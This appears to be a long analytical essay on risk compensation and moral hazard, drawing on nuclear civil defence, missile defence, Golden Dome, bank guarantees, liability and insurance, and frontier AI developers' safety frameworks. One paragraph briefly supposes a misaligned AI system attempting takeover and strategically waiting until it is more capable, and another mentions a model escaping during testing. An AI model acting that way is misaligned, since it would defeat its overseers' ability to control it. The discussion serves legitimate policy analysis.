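A small change in the probability of war could decide which side was right. Suppose a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, so the expected loss is 2 million lives. If the chance of war stayed the same, shelters that cut the deaths to 60 million would reduce the expected loss to 1.2 million. If Kahn was right and the firmer threat halved the chance of war to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 0.6 million, an offset of −0.75. If the critics were right and the chance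 doubled to 4 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 2.4 million, an offset of 1.5. There have been too few nuclear crises to measure a change of one or two percentage points.

### Kennedy's shelters in the Berlin and Cuban crises

In July 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening to end American access to West Berlin. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* recounts how President Kennedy told an audience of 50 million that the United States would meet force with greater force. In the same speech he asked Congress for $93 million to shelter the population from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads.

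Kennedy's administration gave more than one reason for the civil defence programme. In *How You Can Survive Fallout*, Kennedy (1961) argued for shelters as insurance, telling readers of *Life* magazine that he did not believe war could solve any of the world's problems, but that "the decision is not ours alone". The reasoning of his head of civil defence, Steuart Pittman, was closer to Kahn's. In Time's *Civil Defense*, Pittman described the programme as a chance to show "the will to face up to thermonuclear warfare", and said that it carried a message to potential enemies.

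The shelter programme did not obviously make Kennedy bolder. In 1961 some of his staff, who saw the Pentagon's war plans as catastrophic, proposed a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union if a military confrontation developed over Berlin. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, Kennedy knew of the plan but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about the effect of shelters because few existed, and the government was still surveying buildings for suitable space.

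A year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy did connect protection with a risky decision. He thought the Soviet Union might fire its missiles in Cuba if the United States invaded, and asked Pittman whether the government could evacuate the cities within range first. Pittman replied that evacuation might make some sense if they knew there would be no nuclear response, but that protection against fallout was limited. The United States did not invade. Kennedy may simply have been worried about the people within range, but better protection could have removed one objection to an invasion.

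### Whether Soviet shelters emboldened Soviet leaders

American officials asked the same question about Soviet leaders, who had spent far more on civil defence. The National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977), a top-secret memorandum by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, summarises a draft intelligence study. The Soviet Union had about 117,000 full-time civil defence workers and blast shelters for virtually all its leaders. Duplicating the programme would have cost the United States about $2 billion a year, when it was spending less than $100 million.

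The study estimated what would happen if the United States attacked Soviet economic targets with 2,200 weapons. The results depended mostly on whether there was time to evacuate the cities.

| Time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
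| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

At the midpoint of each range, two or three days of preparation would cut deaths from 60 million to 17.5 million. The probability of war would have to more than triple to cancel that reduction. With over a week to prepare, it would have to rise eightfold.

Even so, the study concluded that these defences "will not embolden" Soviet leaders to deliberately expose their country to a higher risk of nuclear attack. The leaders almost certainly believed that civil defence improved their country's chance of survival, but they could not be confident about how well it would work. They also could not prevent massive damage to industry and economic breakdown.

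This is the most direct evidence against the idea that civil defence makes leaders bolder, but it is an American judgement about what Soviet leaders thought. OTA's later study, available on Atomic Archive, acknowledges that nobody knew how those leaders rated their own programme. The CIA's public study, *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), also found that Soviet strategic writers treated civil defence as part of military strategy, not only as a way to save lives.

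Statistical comparisons of crises cannot show whether protection makes leaders bolder. No country has had good enough protection to expect little damage from a nuclear war, so there is no group of well-protected leaders to compare with the rest. Researchers can compare countries with larger and smaller arsenals, but arsenal size does not measure protection. Crises also lead governments to build shelters, as the Berlin crisis did, so shelters and danger can increase together even if shelters make nobody bolder. Researchers on seat belts faced a similar problem.

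### Evacuation plans and their critics

Protection against a nuclear attack also depends on what the attacker does next. In a 1978 analysis described by OTA on Atomic Archive, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that evacuation might limit Soviet deaths to 25 to 35 million, but that some 50 million might die if the United States aimed at the evacuees. In another estimate, 70 to 85 million people died despite a completely successful evacuation when the United States used its reserve weapons against the evacuees and exploded its weapons at ground level, which creates more fallout.

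Researchers at Boeing were more optimistic. They estimated that if people walked away from the cities for a day and dug simple shelters, an attack would kill about 4 per cent of the Soviet population, compared with 27 per cent without the shelters. The agency and Boeing disagreed partly about practical matters, such as how many evacuees would be protected from fallout, and partly about whether the United States would try to kill the evacuees.

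Evacuation can also be dangerous even if it makes nobody bolder, because a rival may take it as a sign that an attack is coming. In the study on Atomic Archive, OTA noted that a Soviet evacuation could make an American attack more likely, and counted this among the reasons Soviet leaders might leave people in the cities even before starting a war themselves.

Around 1980 the United States had its own evacuation plans, known as crisis relocation. If war seemed near, people would leave the cities and other likely targets for the countryside. The plans followed a wider change in strategy. Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe proposals for a major expansion of civil defence to protect civilians from the effects of a limited Soviet attack. This protection was meant to make an American threat to fight a limited nuclear war more believable, which was close to Kahn's argument.

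Critics disputed that such a war could stay limited in any useful sense. Drell and von Hippel report calculations in which any militarily significant strike on the other side's forces would kill too many people for the war to be meaningfully called limited. A Cato Institute paper called crisis relocation the "companion strategy" of limited nuclear war and questioned whether either was viable.

If the critics were right, confidence in relocation would have been more dangerous than confidence in good shelters, because a leader who trusted a plan that did not work would accept a higher risk of war without any reduction in deaths. There is no good evidence that any American president did so.

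### How the public responded

Kennedy's speech in July 1961 set off a national craze for fallout shelters, as American Heritage recounts, and did not calm the public. School drills and some official plans were meant to reassure people, but by asking families to prepare for fallout, Kennedy also told them that war was possible.

The interest did not last. A government-sponsored history from ORAU, a research consortium, describes the Kennedy years as civil defence's period of greatest growth and support so far, including a nationwide system of fallout shelters. But in August 1962, with Congress still considering his programme, Kennedy (1962) complained in a letter about how much the sense of urgency fluctuated. Public interest in protection seems to have risen and fallen with fear of war, which is the opposite of what we would expect if protection made the public complacent.

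None of this shows whether voters with shelters became more willing to fight over Berlin. Someone might build a shelter because she was terrified of war, then support a tougher policy because she had one. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know how the same people's views changed after they gained protection, not just how many shelters were built.

### Why a weak defence can reward striking first

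Missile defence can make war more likely even if it doesn't give leaders false confidence or change public attitudes. Suppose two rival countries, North and South, each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and North builds a defence that can stop 100. If South launches all its warheads, 900 still get through, so the defence hardly helps.

Now suppose North strikes first and destroys 850 of South's warheads before South can launch them. South retaliates with the remaining 150. The defence stops 100 of these, so only 50 arrive. It has stopped two thirds of the weakened retaliation, compared with the tenth it would stop in a full attack.

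The last warheads in a large attack add relatively few deaths, because the first ones have already hit the biggest cities. Suppose 50 warheads would kill 40 million people in North, 150 would kill 80 million, and 900 or more would kill 100 million.

| Who strikes first | Deaths in North without the defence | Deaths in North with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| South | 100 million | 100 million |
| North | 80 million | 40 million |

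If North's leaders want only to save as many of their own people as possible, they accept the certain deaths from striking first only when they think South is likely enough to be about to attack. That chance must be above 80 per cent without the defence, but only above 40 per cent with it. Strategists call a situation stable against a first strike when neither side has much to gain from attacking first, even in a crisis. By lowering the threshold for striking, North's defence makes the situation less stable.

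South can do the same calculation. It now has more reason to fear losing its missiles, and so to launch them early in a crisis. North knows this and becomes more worried. Each side may then attack out of fear of the other, although both would prefer peace.

South could also restore its ability to retaliate by building more weapons. For 150 warheads to get past the defence, 250 would have to survive North's first strike. If North can still destroy 85 per cent of them, South needs about 1,670 warheads in total. A defence against 100 warheads could therefore lead South to build nearly 700 more. Both countries would be better off if South instead hid its missiles at sea or on mobile launchers, so that a quarter of the original 1,000 warheads survived. South could then wait in a crisis without risking its ability to retaliate.

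The effect also depends on what the defence protects. If North defended its missile bases instead of its cities, it would keep more of its weapons after an attack, so South would gain less by striking first. If somebody fired ten missiles by accident, a working defence could save millions of lives with no offset.

### From McNamara's speech to the Strategic Defense Initiative

The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against a large missile defence in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the Soviet Union would respond by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel the protection, so both countries would spend heavily and neither would be safer. Such a response would be an offset of about 1. In the same speech, he announced a much smaller defence directed mainly at China, which was only beginning to build a nuclear arsenal.

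The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty left both populations open to retaliation, so neither government could expect missile defences to protect it if it struck first.

The treaty did not stop the arms race. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles during the 1970s, although neither could build a nationwide defence. They evidently had other reasons to build more weapons, so it is hard to say how many of the weapons they built before the treaty were a response to defences.

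In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a far more ambitious defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". The United States eventually gave it up because of high costs, technical difficulties and too little political support, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. Because the United States never built the shield, the episode cannot show how Soviet leaders would have responded to one that worked.

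The episode does show that a rival may respond to a defence that is still only a plan. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined its research on the new defence to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The dispute over missile defence delayed arms control but did not prevent it. The two countries agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to reduce their long-range weapons.

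### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers, later known as Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors would account for about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost.

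The Pentagon's actual plan is smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has put its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the two stages he announced in September. By 2028, the Pentagon plans to combine existing systems to defend against a limited attack by a "rogue" state and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 system could be little more than existing interceptors in Alaska with a few additions.

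The later stage may never happen. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April and that Trump has asked for $18 billion more. Democrats, who have questioned the programme's cost and necessity, take control of Congress in January, and Guetlein has said he will not pursue the space-based interceptors if he cannot make them affordable, according to Adevărul. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports his warning that the whole effort would probably end without more funding. For now, work continues with money the Pentagon has already committed, his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

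Russia and China object that the programme undermines first-strike stability. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned that a country could strike first and then use its missile defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is North's calculation in the example. The two governments also predicted that such policies would spur an arms race and obstruct arms control.

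Russia and China repeated their objection in May 2026, claiming that Golden Dome poses "an obvious threat to strategic stability" (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*). In October a Russian foreign ministry official claimed that the United States would soon place weapons in space (RIA Novosti, *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД*, 2026).

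In a passage quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*, CBO concludes that the full system might deter or defeat small raids by a major power, but could also lead that power to launch larger ones. The system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

So far, the evidence of a response to Golden Dome consists mostly of statements. Russia and China both have diplomatic reasons to exaggerate the threat, and China was already expanding its nuclear forces before Trump's order. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, notes that their 2026 statement also endorsed a freeze on warhead numbers at the levels set by New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty had expired that February. Endorsing a freeze would be odd for a country that had already decided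 to build enough warheads to overwhelm the shield, though governments do not always act on what they endorse.

The first stage may even help stability, because a country whose leaders can survive a surprise attack does not have to launch its missiles at the first warning. But Russia and China have to plan for what the United States might have in 2035, and they cannot be sure that it will stop at the first stage.

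### Where the comparison with AI fails

South builds more missiles because it wants to be able to destroy North's cities, whereas AI developers compete with each other for customers and prestige. A hospital that patches its computers does not deprive them of either. The strongest argument against missile defence therefore has no direct equivalent among AI companies. Better protection may still encourage them to race, as it does in models of competition between developers, but they do not need a more dangerous AI system to overcome society's defences.

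The argument does apply to people who use AI to attack society. A criminal who cannot break into a hospital may look for a school with weaker security, much as an attacker could redirect its missiles at evacuees. A hostile government may develop better cyberweapons because its rival has improved its defences. If a government could use AI to disable most of an enemy's cyberweapons and block the rest, it might also have a reason to strike first. But this rivalry would be between states that use AI, and would not by itself make AI developers less careful.

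Deterrence also works differently against a misaligned AI system. Kahn's argument depended on Soviet leaders who wanted to keep their country and their power, and could judge whether an American threat was serious. A misaligned system might not value anything a government could threaten, and a secure power grid would not make the threat of shutdown a stronger deterrent. Hardening could still make an attempted takeover less likely to succeed. A system that could estimate its chances might then give up the attempt, or wait until it was more capable.

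## Public backstops and moral hazard

A public backstop changes who pays for the damage from a disaster, whereas levees and missile shields reduce the damage itself. Most of the evidence on the moral hazard that backstops can create comes from banking.

### How an implicit guarantee works

An implicit guarantee is a rescue that people expect even though no law promises it. The collapse of a large bank could damage the whole economy, so the government would probably save the bank, and lenders know this.

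The American think tank Brookings (2016) gives an example. A lender believes a large bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and that it would lose 40 per cent of its money if the bank failed. It therefore expects to lose 0.4 per cent a year. If it sees a 75 per cent chance that a government rescue would prevent any loss, it expects to lose only 0.1 per cent, so it can accept an interest rate 0.3 percentage points lower.

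The guarantee also makes the interest rate the bank pays less sensitive to the risks it takes. Suppose the bank could make riskier loans that earned an extra 0.5 percentage points but raised its chance of failure from 1 to 3 per cent. Without the guarantee, lenders would demand another 0.8 points, so the bank would not make the loans. With the guarantee, they would demand only another 0.2 points, and the bank would go ahead. Lenders would also have less reason to check how the bank used their money.

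Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments tried to limit moral hazard by leaving it unclear whether they would rescue a failing bank. Investors still accepted lower returns on large banks' bonds (IMF, 2014), and the rescues of 2008 removed most of the doubt.

A guarantee can also make a bank more careful. It lowers the bank's borrowing costs, which makes the bank more valuable to its owners, and they would lose that value if it failed. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, as Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) acknowledge in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*.

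### Deposit insurance before and during the crisis

Deposit insurance explicitly guarantees the money people keep in a bank. It helps prevent rumours from setting off a rush of withdrawals, which can destroy a healthy bank, but it also gives insured depositors little reason to avoid a reckless bank.

*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2000) examined 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and concluded that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable. The harm was greater where the insurance was generous and institutions were weak.

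Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2012), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, compared 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries before and during the global financial crisis. Banks in countries with deposit insurance were riskier than banks elsewhere from 2004 to 2006, but safer from 2007 to 2009. The earlier difference was larger, so deposit insurance was associated with more risk over the six years as a whole. Demirgüç-Kunt added in the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* that the greater safety during the crisis may be little comfort if the insurance helped cause the instability.

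Anginer and colleagues used each country's insurance arrangements in 2003, so the crisis could not have caused those arrangements. Countries with and without insurance may still have differed in other ways. The overall result also measures risk rather than losses, and preventing one bank run in a crisis could outweigh the harm from several years of slightly riskier lending.

### The borrowing advantage of large banks

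The IMF estimated how much less the most important banks paid to borrow because lenders expected a rescue. Its dollar figures cover only banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system.

| Region | Borrowing advantage in 2013 (percentage points) | Yearly value in 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 0.15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 0.25–0.60 | $25–110 billion |
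| United Kingdom | 0.20–0.60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 0.60–0.90 | $90–300 billion |

Some people in the industry objected that large banks might pay less to borrow because they are safer. The IMF therefore relied mainly on methods that try to account for differences in risk, but its estimates still range widely, which shows how uncertain they are. The estimates also measure only the subsidy, not how much extra risk the banks took because of it.

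The American guarantee seems to have weakened since the crisis. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that investors now consider a rescue of the largest US banks much less likely. It estimated that, after adjusting for insolvency risk, borrowing from large investors had become about 170 per cent more expensive for these banks. The estimated chance that the government would let one of them fail if it became insolvent more than doubled, according to the Australian National University, where Berndt and Zhu work.

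### What happened when Germany removed its guarantees

Governments usually introduce guarantees during a crisis, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the crisis. Germany provides a better test. Its public savings banks had long benefited from state guarantees, which private banks considered unfair. In July 2001, under pressure from the European Union, Germany agreed to phase out the guarantees by 2005.

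Gropp and colleagues studied these savings banks' business loans from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped some of their riskiest borrowers and chose new borrowers more carefully. The average borrower's score on a measure of financial health rose by 7.5 per cent, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. Borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest even though they were safer than before.

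This happened despite a recession, and a comparison group of 877 German banks without the guarantees took more risk over the same period. Savings banks with the riskiest borrowers before 2001 improved the most. These results suggest that the guarantees had encouraged risky lending.

But most of the savings banks' money came from depositors, who still had deposit insurance. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2011), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, cite the German government's economic advisers, who therefore thought the change should not affect savings banks. Investors demanded more interest on savings banks' bonds after the announcement, but the gap over risk-free bonds rose only from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points. That seems a small increase to explain such large changes in lending.

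Fischer and colleagues found the opposite response among the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that lost the same guarantees. These banks began lending to riskier companies, at lower interest rates than other banks charged. Those that stood to lose the most from the decision changed their lending the most. Schnabel and Körner (2012) found that the savings banks also took more risk, because higher borrowing costs left them with less to lose.

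The German evidence is therefore weaker than the savings bank study alone suggests. But the experience of the Landesbanken does not show that guarantees make banks careful. They could still issue guaranteed bonds until 2005, and they issued many and invested heavily in risky American mortgages. For four years they could take risks with money borrowed on the state's credit, knowing that this advantage would soon end. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the transition had been too long.

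### Supervision, capital and premiums

Supervision can prevent much of the harm from a guarantee. Anginer and colleagues found that where supervisors had strong powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers, full deposit insurance did not increase the risk to the banking system in years without a crisis. Where supervisors were weak, full insurance was associated with more risk even during the crisis.

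Capital rules make owners risk more of their own money. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, funded partly by $4 million of its owners' money, and it loses $10 million. The owners lose $4 million, and lenders or taxpayers lose the other $6 million. If the owners had been required to put in $12 million, they would have borne the whole loss. The IMF recommended higher capital requirements for the most important banks, or a levy based on how much they owe. The levy could help pay for rescues, but it would not reward a bank for being careful unless it also varied with risk.

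All German savings banks pay into funds that support members in trouble. In December 2003 they announced that riskier banks would have to contribute more, and that the funds would monitor members more closely. Borrowers' financial health improved further over the next three years. Gropp and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence that the new rules helped, but the banks may still have been adjusting to the loss of the state guarantees.

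### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear power industry must pay after a radiation accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap equals the maximum insurance available to the industry. They note that the law is meant to compensate victims quickly, but that capping liability does not limit the damage itself.

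A nuclear operator would owe the same for damage ten times the liability cap as for damage just above it, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Operators still have other reasons to be careful, because they could lose an expensive reactor in an accident and they need a federal licence to run one.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could similarly certify AI developers and cap the liability of those that meet strict safety standards. This could work if certification required much more care than companies would otherwise take, but with weak standards, developers would get the cap for doing little more than they already do. Kierans and colleagues also want AI companies to remain responsible when others misuse their systems, much as nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate.

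### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

Resilience differs from a bailout because it reduces the damage instead of paying for it. But smaller damage can mean smaller compensation claims, which might give a developer less reason to be careful. Whether it does depends on how much the developer could have paid.

Suppose an AI accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and better defences would reduce this to $4 billion. The defences would save society $6 billion per accident, but a developer that can pay at most $1 billion would go bankrupt and lose that amount either way.

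Now suppose that further testing would cost the developer $100 million and cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent. The table compares this developer with one that could pay for all the damage, assuming courts would make each developer pay as much of the damage as it could.

| | Expected payments avoided by testing, before defences | Expected payments avoided by testing, after defences | Expected damage, before and after defences |
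|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for everything | $200 million, so it tests | $80 million, so it stops testing | $300 million, then $200 million |
| Can pay $1 billion | $20 million, so it does not test | $20 million, so it does not test | $500 million, then $200 million |

The developer that can pay for all the harm reacts to the defences, with an offset of 0.44. The other developer does not react, like the one in Trammell's model that bears none of the harm from a catastrophe. Its offset is zero because it was not testing even before the defences, so a low offset can be a sign that liability was already failing.

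The defences could still affect the second developer's decisions if some accidents were small enough for it to pay for. Suppose nine accidents in ten would cause $0.5 billion of damage and the tenth would cause $95.5 billion. The average damage is again $10 billion, but the developer's average payment is only $0.55 billion. If defences cut the damage from every accident by 60 per cent, the average damage falls to $4 billion and the average payment to $0.28 billion, which roughly halves the developer's financial incentive to avoid an accident.

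Defences that prevent accidents, instead of making them milder, can also reduce the developer's caution. If they stopped six in ten of the accidents that would otherwise happen, testing would save the developer $8 million instead of $20 million, so it would no longer pay for a test that cost $15 million.

Some frontier developers could pay far more than $1 billion, although a serious accident could destroy much of their value. Even the richest developer could not pay for the damage from a severe pandemic. The example therefore applies to small developers in moderate disasters and to every developer in the largest ones.

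### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

The clearest public argument about an AI backstop was over financing data centres, not compensating victims. In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investment. She said loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). OpenAI's plans would cost more than $1 trillion. If OpenAI borrowed the whole amount, cutting the interest rate by 0.3 percentage points, as in the Brookings example, would save about $3 billion a year.

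Friar soon retracted the suggestion, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)).

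David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reported. Unnamed officials also told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

OpenAI did want other kinds of public support. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes the company's earlier request to the White House for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles". A tax credit makes a data centre cheaper whether or not the project succeeds, whereas a loan guarantee pays out only if the borrower defaults. The guarantee therefore creates more moral hazard, although either could speed up AI development by making computing power cheaper.

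These denials do not rule out an implicit guarantee. Lenders to large banks expected rescues that no government had promised, and lenders to AI companies could come to expect the same if hospitals and government departments depended on those companies. OpenAI's remarks are not evidence that lenders already expect a rescue. It would be evidence if AI companies could borrow at lower interest rates than their finances justified.

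A financial rescue and protection from physical harm affect different risks. If OpenAI built too many data centres and could not repay its loans, a rescue would protect its lenders but leave the power grid just as vulnerable to a cyberattack. Securing the grid would not help OpenAI repay its loans.

A public backstop could create moral hazard if an AI accident bankrupted a developer and the government rescued it because too many public services relied on its models. The developer's owners and lenders would then have less to fear from causing an accident. A government could reduce this hazard by keeping the services running while letting the owners and lenders take their losses.

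### Liability rules and compulsory insurance

The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. American courts can still hold a developer liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards can already influence what courts consider reasonable. But following common practice is not always a defence. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though many tugboats lacked one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with that of the lost cargo.

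The same comparison could make the legal standard less strict as society becomes more resilient. In the earlier example, the test costs $100 million and prevents $200 million in expected damage before the defences improve, so a court might consider skipping it negligent. After they improve, the test prevents only $80 million, and a court might consider skipping it reasonable.

Negligence rules can still work better than strict liability for a developer that cannot pay in full. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose a test costs $40 million, an accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and the developer can pay only $1 billion. Under strict liability, testing cuts the developer's expected payments from $50 million to $30 million, and that $20 million saving is less than the test costs. If testing were enough to avoid a finding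 of negligence, it would save the whole $50 million, so the developer would test. The court would need to know what the developer had tested, which is one reason for the detailed safety records that Kierans and colleagues recommend.

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with a developer's inability to pay. If the developer had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million without the test and $300 million with it. The developer would spend $100 million on the test to save $200 million on its premium. If the insurer charged everyone $400 million, testing would not lower the developer's premium.

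Private insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest accidents, so a public insurer of last resort might have to take on some of the risk. Suppose private insurers covered the first $3 billion of damage and the government covered the other $7 billion for free. Testing would cut the private premium by only $60 million, so the developer would not test. If the government also charged according to risk, testing would save another $140 million and become worthwhile again.

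That charge would be hard to set because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to base it on. Deposit insurance has a similar problem. Anginer and colleagues report that critics worry governments may lack the information or incentives to assess banks' risks correctly.

Insurers can also require a deductible, meaning that customers pay the first part of any loss. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, describe how deductibles discourage drivers from being careless about minor accidents. A deductible would do less to prevent AI catastrophes, because it cannot usefully exceed what the developer can pay, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to enforce payment.

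## Whether frontier developers' pace responds to society's defences

Liability and insurance would give AI developers a financial reason to care how well society can withstand an accident. The largest developers' safety policies and their conduct in 2026 give some idea of whether they already take this into account.

If developers respond to society's defences, they are likely to hold back a dangerous model until banks, hospitals and power companies have prepared for it, release it sooner if the preparations go well, and cite those defences when they explain their decisions. If rivalry and revenue determine their pace, release dates are likely to follow competitors' launches and the need for income, and developers are unlikely to say much about the state of the power grid.

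Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might generally race its rivals and still wait a month for an important patch. Developers may also slow down because they doubt that they can control their own models during training and testing, a concern that mattered a great deal in 2026.

A developer decides how fast to train new models, when to release them, and what safeguards to put on them. Society's defences should mainly affect the last two decisions, because a model that nobody outside the company can use does little harm outside it, unless someone steals it or it gets out during a test.

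### Outside defences in Google's safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a document listing the capabilities a developer considers most dangerous and the precautions it plans to take when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

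Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest link between precautions and outside defences. For each dangerous capability, Google recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Level 2+ is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a government.

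| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's view of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Level 2+ | Hard to build against some of these threats |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | Level 2+ | Society could respond to a theft with automated cyberdefence and adaptation |
| Manipulate beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Level 2+ | Social defences are viable |
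| Substantially speed up AI development | Level 3 | A theft could weaken society's ability to adapt to AI |
| Do all the work of any AI research team at Google | Level 4 | There may be no effective defence |

Google's reasoning about cyberattacks is a clear example of risk compensation. Google accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that could aid cyberattacks, but argues that, given the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation", stricter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

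Suppose stricter security would cost $300 million and cut the chance of a theft from 4 to 1 per cent. If a theft would do $20 billion of damage, the stricter security prevents $600 million in expected damage, so it is worth buying. If better defences limit the damage to $4 billion, it prevents only $120 million, so a company that weighs costs against benefits drops it. Expected damage then falls from $200 million to $160 million. It would have fallen to $40 million if the company had kept the stricter security, so the offset is 0.75.

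However, Google refers only to *potential* defences. If the company in the example relaxed its security in advance and the defences were never built, expected damage would be $800 million, four times the starting amount.

It is uncertain how much this reasoning affects Google's conduct. Google recommends the same level of security for models that could help with biological weapons, although it considers defences against some of these weapons hard to build. It reasons that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to have the skills to steal it. The recommendations are also minimums, and Google says its own security may often exceed them.

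Defences could also influence Google indirectly. Google can consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models when it decides how strong a released model's safeguards must be. If well-protected hospitals discouraged criminals from trying to use models to attack them, the small number of attempts could justify weaker safeguards, even if nobody at Google had considered the hospitals' defences.

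### OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about rivals

Outside defences play a smaller part in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its highest level of biological risk, Critical, includes models that could help an expert create a new threat capable of killing millions, "with few available societal safeguards". If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness, but the halt can end even if society is no better prepared.

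Resilience could matter more when OpenAI decides which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI requires, among other things, that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy in practice. The framework could therefore stop covering a slow-moving harm if society became good at remedying it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The company added that many of the problems required solutions at "a systemic or societal level". This was OpenAI's view of who should deal with persuasion, and does not show that society had already dealt with it.

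OpenAI's framework is more explicit about rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

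Google can also consider how well other companies protect their public models. Both arguments are about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already use an unguarded model, a second one may help them little. This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, because the company takes less care when society is already in more danger.

In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

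Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI explains that in the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

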